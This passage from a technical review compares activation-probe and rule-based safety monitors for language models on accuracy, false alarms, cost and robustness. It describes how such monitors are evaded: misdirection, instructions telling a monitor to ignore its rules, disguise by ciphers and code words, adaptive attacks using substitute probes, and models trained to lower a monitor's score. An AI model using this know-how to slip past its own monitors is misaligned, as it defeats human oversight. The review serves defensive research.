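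The classifier without rules did better here, flagging 3 percent of the UltraChat conversations and almost none from DialogueSum. So the rules reduced false alarms on the controls written for them but not on unselected conversations. With recall of about 91 percent and a 3 percent false alarm rate, roughly one in 34 of the classifier's alarms would be correct, compared with one in 94 for GAVEL.

Two features of GAVEL's design may explain this. First, an ordinary conversation can trigger any of the rules. If nine rules each fire wrongly on 1 percent of conversations, independently of one another, at least one fires on 8.6 percent. Second, GAVEL's window is usually the whole conversation, so false alarms become more likely as conversations get longer. A conversation of 3,000 tokens has 600 five-token segments. If the detector wrongly reports an element in one segment out of 10,000, it will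 report that element by mistake in about 6 percent of such conversations. Rules that require several elements give some protection, but in a long conversation there are many chances for all of them to be detected. An operator could use a shorter window, but might then miss a scam that develops slowly.

### Rules on sparse autoencoder features

Aswal and Hudelot compared their rules on SAE features with a text classifier and with the refusals of the protected model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

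| | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Best rule** | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| **Llama-Guard-3-1B** | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| **The model's own refusals** | 21.6% | 1.6% |

Aswal and Hudelot rank the methods by the percentage of harmful prompts blocked minus the percentage of safe prompts blocked, which favours the rule (57 points against 39 for Llama Guard). This measure gives both error rates equal weight, which would make sense only if harmful and safe prompts were about equally common and the two errors about equally serious. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, only 0.4 percent of the prompts the rule blocks would be harmful. Llama Guard blocked none of 250 safe prompts, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.2 percent. Even at that rate, 3 percent of the prompts it blocks would be harmful.

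The safe prompts were general questions rather than near misses like GAVEL's controls, so a safeguard that blocks a fifth of them would be unusable in most products. The researchers also searched for the best threshold method and settings for each rule, apparently on the same 500 prompts, but did not tune Llama Guard. Lowering Llama Guard's threshold could catch more harmful prompts while causing some false alarms, and the rule might then lose its lead in recall.

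The rule differs from Llama Guard in both its input and its decision method, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Training an ordinary classifier on the same 134 features would have separated them. A count such as "at least eight features on one token" is an explicit rule, but someone who reads it learns little about which content it forbids.

### Learned boundaries against ordinary neural networks

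For a more direct comparison of decision methods, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the same activations as the Safety Polytope, with about the same number of parameters. They then measured how accurately each method separated safe from unsafe examples.

| Model | Safety Polytope | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama2-7B** | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| **Ministral-8B** | 90.8% | 92.9% |
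| **Qwen2-1.5B** | 84.0% | 87.6% |

Restricting the decision to a set of inequalities therefore lowered accuracy by between 2 and 6 percentage points. A network with five more layers did about as well as the polytope on two of the models and varied more between training runs, so a more flexible classifier isn't always better. The polytope also defended the models better when the researchers used each method for steering, so classification accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a method steers.

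The polytope's accuracy on the 14 BeaverTails harm categories varied erratically with the number of faces. For animal abuse on Ministral-8B, it was 50 percent with one face, 94 percent with 20 and 61 percent with 50. The results also need some caution because, in at least eight of the 14 categories, the tables for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B have one accuracy and standard deviation in common, which looks like a copying error.

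The follow-up by Uehara and colleagues reports higher accuracy with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. With two faces per category, accuracy was 96 to 99 percent for most categories. A single model for all categories, with 36 faces, correctly classified 94.0 percent of 29,414 test cases and wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of the safe ones. Replacing the flat faces with cones raised its accuracy to 95.6 percent. The training and test examples came from the same dataset, and the researchers describe their study as mainly about classification within that dataset.

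A further test, on 482 other prompts and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, compared the polytope with NemoGuard, an NVIDIA text classifier with 8 billion parameters.

| | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model alone** | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| **With polytope** | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| **With NemoGuard on the output** | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| **With NemoGuard on the input** | 82.4% | 89.4% |

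The polytope blocked the most harmful prompts, a result Uehara and colleagues emphasise, but the model already refused most of them, so the safeguards should be compared by how much each added. If the polytope only adds blocks to the model's own refusals, it blocked about 10 percent of the harmful prompts that the model would have answered and 7 percent of the helpful ones, which is barely better than blocking prompts at random. NemoGuard also added very little. The gain of 1.7 percentage points represents at most eight prompts, so the test is too small to rank the methods, but the polytope showed no sign of the accuracy it had on BeaverTails.

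### Probes on unfamiliar data

Learned probes can still rank cases better than a small text classifier on unfamiliar data, as they did on XSTest and OR-Bench. But a threshold set on other data can fail badly, as it did in Sadhu and colleagues' experiment. GAVEL had a milder form of the same problem when its false alarm rate rose from almost zero on its controls to 8.8 percent on UltraChat.

Results on long conversations also depend on how a monitor turns many token scores into one verdict. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways of doing this on Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's output is

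*p*(*A*) = σ(*f*(*A*)),

where *A* has one row of activations per token, *f* reduces all the rows to a single number, and σ turns that number into a probability. One version of *f*, the maximum of rolling means, averages the scores over a short sliding window and keeps the highest average. Suppose six tokens score 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The plain average is 1, while the highest average over two neighbouring tokens is 3. If only one token had scored 3, the rolling maximum would be 1.5. The method can therefore find a short harmful passage in a long conversation and still discount an isolated spike. GAVEL's rule that one appearance is enough has no such protection beyond its five-token segments. An attention probe goes further and learns which tokens to give more weight.

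### Running cost

Activation monitors add little computation because they reuse activations the protected model has already computed. Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token on one graphics card, and GAVEL's detector added 0.21 milliseconds, or less than 1 percent. For a 600-token reply, the detector would add about 0.13 seconds to roughly 19 seconds of generation. It needs about 150 megabytes of memory, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter text classifier at 16 bits per parameter.

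Uehara and colleagues measured 0.18 milliseconds for a single polytope check and about 59 milliseconds for a single NemoGuard check, and describe theirs as some 330 times faster. They propose running the polytope check at every token, which would take 108 milliseconds in total for a 600-token reply, longer than one NemoGuard check of the finished reply. The user would hardly notice the delay, though, because it is spread over the whole reply. An operator who has only the text must first run a model on it to get the internal state, which removes most of the time saved.

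*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* proposes running a low-compute probe on every conversation and a model that takes more compute only where it is needed. In the base-rate example, GAVEL has an 8.8 percent false positive rate and flags 88,862 of a million conversations. If a text classifier with 94 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate then checks only these, it confirms 893 cases of misuse and wrongly flags 879 harmless conversations. About half of the final alarms are correct, and the classifier has processed only 9 percent of the conversations. This assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. A bank's genuine security notice could well trigger both, and the second check would help much less with conversations like that.

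## Tests of whether internal rules can be circumvented

Most of the misuse in the benchmark comparisons was undisguised. How well a safeguard holds up against people who try to hide misuse depends on what they know. Some users only reword or disguise a request, while others know which monitor the operator uses and adapt to it. The monitored model produces the activations that the monitor reads, and it could also work against the monitor. The published tests of written rules on activations deal almost entirely with rewording.

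### Rewording and disguise

Rozenfeld and colleagues altered their misuse conversations in three ways. For "misdirection", they mixed the harmful text with a large amount of harmless, unrelated text. For "goal hijacking", they added text telling the monitor to ignore its instructions. For "evasion", they told a language model that a monitor was checking the conversation and asked it to make the conversation less conspicuous. An attack counted as successful if any harmful text got past the monitor, because an attacker could delete the harmless parts afterwards.

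The table gives recall, averaged over the nine kinds of misuse.

| | GAVEL | GPT-4 with the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| **No manipulation** | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Misdirection** | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| **Goal hijacking** | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| **Evasion** | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Under misdirection, GAVEL's recall stayed above 85 percent in every category. GPT-4's recall fell to 12 percent for delusions, 15 percent for elections, and nearly zero for tax and e-commerce scams.

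Misdirection left GAVEL's recall unchanged to two decimal places in six of the nine categories. This is probably largely because GAVEL counts a cognitive element as present if the detector finds it anywhere in the conversation, and none of the nine rules contains a "not". Extra text can therefore add elements, but it can't cancel one that the detector has already found. GPT-4 gave a single verdict on the whole conversation, so a large amount of harmless text could outweigh a short harmful passage. A text filter that checked each message separately would have much the same protection as GAVEL, without using activations.

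Goal hijacking works only on a monitor that follows instructions. GAVEL's detector is a small network that outputs probabilities, so it has no instructions to override. The same is true of an ordinary text classifier such as OpenAI's moderation service. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran these tests only on GAVEL and GPT-4. The results show that GAVEL is more robust than a GPT-4 judge, but not whether this is due to its use of activations or its rules.

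The researchers also give no false positive rates for the manipulated conversations. These rates would matter most for misdirection, because GAVEL is more likely to raise false alarms as conversations get longer.

The evasion test is the closest of the three to what a determined user might do, and the gap between GAVEL and GPT-4 was much smaller there. GAVEL did worse than GPT-4 on tax scams, where its recall fell from 0.86 to 0.71. GPT-4's recall on the same scams was 0.91, and 1.0 when it judged without the definitions. The paper doesn't examine the cause, but it may be that GAVEL's tax rule requires both a threat and talk of taxation. The rule would miss a scam whose threats had become too mild for the detector, even if the text was still recognisable as a scam.

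Translation is another way to change the wording while keeping the meaning. GAVEL's recall for tax scams rose from 0.86 to 0.97 in Spanish and 0.98 in Mandarin. For phishing, it stayed at 0.95 in Spanish and fell to 0.86 in Mandarin. False positive rates were at most 2 percent, so GAVEL didn't achieve this recall by flagging everything.

None of these tests targeted GAVEL's detectors, and Rozenfeld and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They expect the attacks to be difficult, because a scam that avoids the monitored behaviour may no longer work as a scam. This argument is more convincing for some elements than for others. A message that phishes for account details has to ask for them in some form, but a tax scam doesn't have to threaten anyone, since fraudsters also promise refunds, which the tax rule doesn't cover.

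### Learned monitors under the same pressure

Before GAVEL, the 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple activation probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and more robust to attack, whatever level of access the attacker had. The two kinds of monitor also made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to use both. If each independently missed 20 percent of violations, only 4 percent would get past both.

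More recent results are less favourable to probes. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) applied four published jailbreak methods to harmful requests and measured how many of the resulting harmful replies each monitor missed. They set each monitor's threshold to give 1 percent false positives on harmless data. These attacks used no knowledge of the monitors.

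| Share of harmful replies missed | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbroken** | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| **DeepInception** | 85% | 77% | 86% |
| **Multilingual** | 66% | 39% | 62% |
| **AutoDAN** | 90% | 88% | 75% |
| **Average** | 76% | 66% | 64% |

On average, the probe was only slightly better than the better of the two text classifiers, and the best monitor varied by attack, though the probe's AUC was never below that of either classifier. On the multilingual attack, the probe's AUC was 0.95, but it missed 62 percent of the harmful replies at its threshold. The thresholds came from ordinary harmless data, and the attacks had evidently pushed the scores of many harmful replies below them.

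These figures aren't directly comparable with GAVEL's recall on translated conversations, because the requests, thresholds and models were different. But they do show that a monitor that reads activations can still become less reliable when the language changes.

### How "and" and "or" affect robustness

A rule that joins concepts with "and" fails if the detector misses any one of them. A rule that joins them with "or" fails only if the detector misses them all. Suppose a disguise lowers the recall of two concept detectors, A and B, from 95 to 70 percent, and each wrongly fires on 2 percent of harmless cases. If their errors are independent, the rules perform as follows:

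| Rule | Recall before | Recall after | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A alone** | 95% | 70% | 2% |
| **A AND B** | 90% | 49% | 0.04% |
| **A OR B** | 99.8% | 91% | 4% |

GAVEL's main claim to precision is that its rules can join conditions with "and", so that a rule applies only when all of them are met. Each condition an operator adds to spare harmless conversations also makes the rule easier to defeat, because the rule will miss a harmful conversation if any one condition isn't detected.

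Each of GAVEL's nine rules requires at least one element that has no alternative. The phishing rule accepts any of three elements in its second part but always requires "creating content". The romance scam rule accepts any of eight elements in one group and either of two in another but always requires emotional engagement. If the detector misses a required element throughout a conversation, the rule does not trigger, however clearly the other elements appear.

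An operator can reduce this weakness by writing a second rule for the same misuse, since the system acts if any rule fires. A rule for talk of taxation together with requests for personal information and payment would catch the fake refund, but it might also flag an assistant that helps someone file a tax return.

A longer conversation can also give the detector more chances to find an element of a rule, because detecting it once is enough. If an element occurs in five places and the detector has an independent 50 percent chance of missing each one, it misses all five only about 3 percent of the time. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a model that rewrites a whole conversation in a milder tone affects every occurrence.

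GAVEL also allows rules to use "not", although its published rules don't. If a rule had an exception such as "unless the topic is fraud prevention", added text on that topic could switch the rule off. GAVEL's good results under misdirection may not apply to rules with exceptions.

### Known attacks on a steered model

The Safety Polytope provides some evidence on combining rules with "or", because it treats an activation as unsafe if it violates any face. Chen and colleagues varied the number of faces and measured how often seven published attacks succeeded. On Llama2-7B, fewer than 0.1 percent succeeded once the polytope had 20 faces. On the other two models, the success rate kept falling up to about 30 faces. Accuracy at telling safe text from unsafe also stopped improving after about 30.

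*BarrierSteer* uses the same logic with curved boundaries. It can combine constraints learned from separate datasets. Adding a constraint for a new kind of attack therefore can't cause the system to miss violations of older constraints, though it can add false alarms.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used nine attack methods. For each model, they trained the polytope on activations from 80 percent of the attack prompts for the three methods that worked best. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded. The Response Check defence examines the model's reply. The neural network uses the same activations and steering procedure as the polytope.

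| Model | No defence | Response Check | Neural network | Safety Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama2-7B** | 13% | 3% | 5% | 0.3% |
| **Ministral-8B** | 56% | 17% | 41% | 3% |
| **Qwen2-1.5B** | 28% | 29% | 16% | 12% |

Both methods read the same activations, so the difference between the last two columns can't come from the input. The difference supports steering with an explicit boundary over steering with an ordinary classifier. However, the boundary is learned, so the result is only weak evidence about rules that people write. A low attack success rate also doesn't mean the model refused properly, since an incoherent reply is also useless to an attacker.

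Steering worked much better against some attacks than others, a difference that is lost in the averages. It cut the success rate of AdaptiveAttack, a method absent from the training data, from 60 to 2 percent on Llama2-7B and from 100 to 14 percent on Ministral-8B, but on Qwen2-1.5B the rate remained at 100 percent. Across the other eight methods, the average success rate on Qwen2-1.5B fell from 18.5 to 0.8 percent. AdaptiveAttack is a published method for attacking language models, and despite its name, Chen and colleagues don't describe adapting it to the polytope.

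They also tried stopping the reply when the polytope detected a violation, instead of steering the model. On Ministral-8B, this blocked AdaptiveAttack completely. But the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 63.4 to 28.5 percent, whereas steering left it almost unchanged. The polytope had evidently been flagging many harmless answers as violations, and steering had made those errors less visible. MMLU also doesn't measure how often a safeguard interferes with harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

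### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Aremu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that an attacker who can identify the direction a probe uses can search for harmful inputs whose activations look harmless. Defenders' own tests show that attacks designed around a probe can work, though the results vary by model. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports such tests of one probe. On a Llama model, the probe caught 65 percent of the attacks chosen to lower its score, and 30 percent succeeded. On a Mistral model, it caught none of the adaptive attacks.

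In another of their tests on Llama, the probe stopped every attack but also every harmless reply. The researchers point out that it was reacting to the style of the opening text, so its perfect score didn't reflect any ability to detect attacks. A robustness result reported without a false positive rate can hide this kind of failure.

Aremu and colleagues try to make the monitor unpredictable. An ordinary probe uses a direction that already exists in the model, so other people with the model and suitable examples can find nearly the same one. Activation watermarking instead uses a random direction *w*, generated from a secret key. The provider fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards *w* when it writes harmful text and away from *w* otherwise. For a token in a harmful passage, the training loss is

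KL_*t* − λ *r*_*t* *c*_*t*,

where *c*_*t* is the cosine similarity between the activation and *w*, summed over the chosen layers. KL_*t* measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight *r*_*t* rises from 0 to 1 over the passage, because harmful content usually becomes more explicit as a reply continues. For harmless text, the minus sign becomes a plus.

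To check a reply, the provider computes a weighted average of the similarities:

*T* = Σ *q*_*t* *c*_*t* / Σ *q*_*t*,

where *q*_*t* is the token's position divided by the length of the reply. If four tokens have similarities of −0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, their weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and *T* is 0.34. The plain average would be 0.2. The monitor flags the reply if *T* exceeds a threshold.

Keeping the key secret matters because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. An attacker who trains a copy of the monitor with a different key therefore learns little about the real direction.

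In the main test, the attacker knows the whole method except the key and can send the model any number of prompts, but never sees the monitor's verdicts. The researchers changed AutoDAN to search for prompts that evade a substitute monitor, then tried those prompts on the real one. The table compares the results with those of the original AutoDAN, which does not account for the monitor.

| Share of harmful replies missed | Attack ignores the monitor | Attack uses a substitute monitor |
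|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 3** | 90% | 85% |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 88% | 79% |
| **Activation probe** | 75% | 93% |
| **Activation watermark** | 68% | 37% |

Against adaptive attacks, the ordinary probe did worst of the four, behind both text classifiers. Rule layers may have the same weakness, since GAVEL's detector also learns from examples that anyone can download. The experiment may understate the weakness of the text classifiers, because the researchers used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard as the substitute for each of them. Both classifiers are public, so an attacker could use an exact copy and would probably do better.

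Aremu and colleagues emphasise that the watermark missed only 37 percent, less than half the rate of any other monitor. But an attacker who knows about the watermark can still use the original AutoDAN, which the watermark missed 68 percent of the time. The two figures come from different sets of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but 68 percent is a better estimate of what this attacker could achieve. If we compare each monitor's worse result, the watermark still has the lowest miss rate, but its lead is much smaller, since the others missed 88 to 93 percent.

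Optimising against several keys at once brought no clear benefit. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts evaded four substitute monitors, and six of those 16 also evaded a fifth monitor that used a different key. With so few cases, the true share of such prompts that evade the fifth monitor could be between 18 and 61 percent.

If an attacker obtains the key, the protection disappears, and the provider has to fine-tune the model again with a new key. Fine-tuning also reduces performance somewhat. Across seven benchmarks, the largest average loss was 2.2 percentage points, on a coding test.

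The researchers didn't test the monitor against attackers who can query it. When a rule triggers a refusal, the refusal can reveal something about the monitor's verdict to these attackers. A silent alert to the operator reveals less but lets the harmful reply through.

### Published rules and secret detectors

Rozenfeld and colleagues want organisations to share their rules and the example texts for each cognitive element. An attacker could then read which combination of elements triggers a refusal. The example texts may be more useful to an attacker than the rules, because anyone with an open model could use them to train a similar detector. The result for the ordinary probe suggests that such a detector can be similar enough to the original to help an attacker.

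Keeping the model private gives only partial protection. Aremu and colleagues developed attacks against a watermarked Mistral model and sent them unchanged to a Qwen model. Without a watermark, Qwen gave harmful replies to between 12 and 32 percent of the attacks. With a watermark, between 0.2 and 13 percent produced a harmful reply that the monitor missed.

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue for openness by comparison with computer security. Organisations have long shared rules for tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which identifies malicious files. Attackers can read many of these rules too, but sharing is still worthwhile because one organisation's discovery can protect the others and more people can correct a bad rule. Many attackers also reuse known methods, so a rule can be useful even if it doesn't stop the most skilled ones.

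The comparison between GAVEL and YARA is weaker for updates. An organisation can usually download a new YARA rule and apply it straight away, but a GAVEL rule also needs a detector trained on the operator's own model. The provider may also not know that a rule needs updating because, as Aremu and colleagues point out, attackers with a local copy of a monitor can search for weaknesses without the provider seeing the attempts.

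These tests follow Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything except its key is public. A detector can serve as the key, but a readable policy rule can't, because the operator can't replace the rule with a random one without changing the policy. For example, an operator could publish the phishing rule but keep secret the directions that represent "creating content" and "personal information".

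In one experiment, Aremu and colleagues invented 20 entities, each with private information that the model memorised, and gave each entity its own secret direction. When the model disclosed an entity's information, the monitor identified the right entity 80 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. Recall for individual entities was also about 80 percent. They didn't combine the directions into rules or test them on broad concepts such as making a threat.

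Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden monitoring could enforce policies that users would contest if they knew about them. If operators published the rules but kept the detectors secret, users would at least know what is forbidden.

### Models that work against their monitor

In GAVEL's evasion test, a language model rewrote the conversations, and the detector then read Mistral-7B's activations on the rewritten text. Mistral-7B took no part in the attempt to avoid detection, so the test doesn't cover a model that hides its own activity from the monitor. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that models can be trained to lower a monitor's score, although unmodified models didn't evade detection when only prompted to.

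Written rules offer no obvious protection against circumvention. If a model lowers the score of one element, any rule that joins it to others with "and" fails to trigger, even though the formula is correct. A filter that checks only the finished text doesn't depend on the activations behind that score, so it could still catch a harmful reply if the harm is visible in the words. This is a stronger reason to use both kinds of monitor than the fact that their errors are uncorrelated on ordinary data.

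Training could also accidentally teach a model to evade a probe. If developers penalise the model whenever the probe fires, it may stop the unwanted behaviour or continue it in a form that the probe no longer detects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares a fixed probe with one that was repeatedly updated as the model changed, and also tests a polytope with 16 faces. Training with updated probes made the models more robust to two kinds of attack, although the training included no attacks.

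The researchers also checked whether linear probes could still detect the target properties after the training, and concluded that this ability needn't be lost. A deployed rule layer might still fail with its old detectors, because the information may be present but lie along a different direction. An operator would therefore have to retest each concept detector after the training and retrain those that had stopped working.

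## What AI companies run in practice

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published papers on activation monitors for their commercial models. Both companies combine a learned probe with a language model that reads text, and neither paper describes a written rule over named concepts. Anthropic writes its policy in plain English but uses the document to generate training data.

### A written policy turned into training data

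*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which took only text as input. They were meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making such a weapon takes many steps. An attacker with an independent 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has only a 0.6 percent chance of getting all ten.

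The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is a list of permitted and forbidden categories. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. It forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the list into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
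2. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques.
4. The researchers add a pool of harmless texts and train two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies.

The reply classifier scores, at every token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. Late in training, its prediction at each token is the highest score so far, so scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the filter works in use, because once it stops a reply, no later text can reverse the decision.

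The classifiers don't use the constitution after training, so to change a category, Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain them. An operator of gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit the prompt. Anyone with the constitution can see what the classifiers are intended to do, as Sharma and colleagues point out, but the classifiers may have learned something different.

### How the first version held up

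Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype, a practice called red-teaming. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict for a product.

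An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless categories. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised compute by 23.7 percent and refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

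The same page describes a public demo in February 2025 that also dealt with chemical weapons. In seven days, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got past all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

### Judging the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined why such attacks worked. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and told the model to assemble and answer it. Others had the model write in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which a filter could not interpret without the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' proof likewise assumes a filter that has access only to the output.

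These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent correctly. Under two of the attacks, its score fell to 49 and 32 percent. The researchers worry about the difference between the two because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance less.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the reply in the context of that prompt. This took about 50 percent more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce compute, the researchers added a classifier about a third of the size, which checked all traffic first and passed about 10 percent of it to the larger one. Together with newer models and faster software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The system still read only text at this point.

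### A probe on every exchange

The final version replaces the small text classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The probe uses activations from all layers because using fewer made it less accurate. It computes a raw score for each token. During training, the researchers average these scores over 16 neighbouring tokens to get *z̄*_*t*, so a single odd token has little effect.

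The training examples have one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. The researchers deal with this by weighting the error at each token:

loss = Σ *w*_*t* · error_*t*, where *w*_*t* = exp(*z̄*_*t*/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*/τ).

Suppose the fake bank message has averaged scores of −3 and −2 at "Dear customer" and 4 at the request for account details. With τ = 1, the setting Anthropic used, the request gets 99.7 percent of the weight. The probe can therefore score the greeting as harmless without being penalised. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the tokens closest to causing a false alarm. The main Safety Polytope experiments did not include this correction.

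Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with their two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. They set every threshold to flag 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic built from its model Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

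Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers, whose scores were more alike. This is the best evidence from an AI company that reading activations helps, since all three monitors are learned classifiers and the decision method is the same. But the probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic built the text classifiers from other models, so the choice of model may explain part of the benefit. A text classifier built on Sonnet 4 might have caught the same attacks, but the operator would have needed to run a second large model.

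The probe itself takes almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

### How the stages decide together

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

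*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −4, the result is −0.15. With a final threshold of 0 (an invented value), the exchange would pass, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The paper calls this a shadow deployment, which usually means the safeguard scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the text classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05 percent for refusal. GAVEL's 8.8 percent false alarm rate on UltraChat is not much higher than the 5.5 percent that Anthropic's probe passed on. That rate would be a serious problem mainly if every alarm led to a refusal.

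The paper compares four systems. A "severe" attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Compute (first design = 100) | Severe attacks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate prompt and reply classifiers** | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| **Exchange classifier** | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
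| **Two text classifiers in sequence** | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Probe, then text classifier** | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large. Anthropic says in its announcement that the added compute is roughly 1 percent of what it takes to run the model.

The announcement also describes the refusal rate as 87 percent lower than the original system's. That figure compares 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, which came from a different set of classifiers with a chemical-weapons policy. The first design in the table refused 0.073 percent, so the reduction from that design is about a third. The two text classifiers in sequence refused even less than the system with the probe. Switching to activations reduced the computation needed, but there is no sign that it reduced false alarms.

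The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the table suggests, because the counts are so small. At the first design's rate of severe attacks, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, but by chance they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. At the rate for the two text classifiers, they would find one or none nearly half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards, half the questions and the protected model between tests.

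In an estimated 1,736 hours, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the system with the probe. None of the paid participants had found one for the two text classifiers either, but expert attackers outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic argues that probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate the model's output more easily than its internal representations. The red-teamers could use the model only through an interface, so they could not optimise directly against its activations. Anthropic's results therefore don't rule out the weakness that Aremu and colleagues exposed with a substitute probe, although an attacker would need a good substitute for a closed model.

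### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They had the most trouble with long prompts. Users can give Gemini about a million tokens, enough for several complete code repositories, but the researchers trained nearly all their probes on short texts to save compute.

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a harmful 100-token request scores 5 at every token, its average is 5. If someone hides that request among 899,900 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average falls to −0.999 and the probe misses it. An attention probe had nearly the same problem.

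Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but ordinary code then has hundreds of thousands of chances to cause a false alarm. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens,

*v̄*_*t* = Σ α_*j* *v*_*j* / Σ α_*j*,

and takes the highest result. Here *v*_*j* is a token's score and α_*j* its learned weight. The probe has ten sets of weights, so it can look for several patterns.

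| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain average** | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| **Attention probe** | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| **Attention probe, highest token only** | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| **Selected probe** | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text** | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

To create the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story. The selected probe missed twice as many of these as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The highest-token probe caught almost all of them, but it also flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts, which makes it unusable as a monitor. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

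Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The researchers had an automated system, AlphaEvolve, write and test about 2,500 other probe designs. The best ones performed about as well as the selected probe and also used the highest score instead of an average.

Kramár and colleagues rank the monitors by combining all the error rates into one figure. Flagging an unrelated harmless prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack, because attacks are rare. In their results table, one version of their probe has an error of 2.50 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results don't support their statement that this version outperforms all the language models they tested. They elsewhere use the word "comparable", which is fairer, especially as the margins of error are wide.

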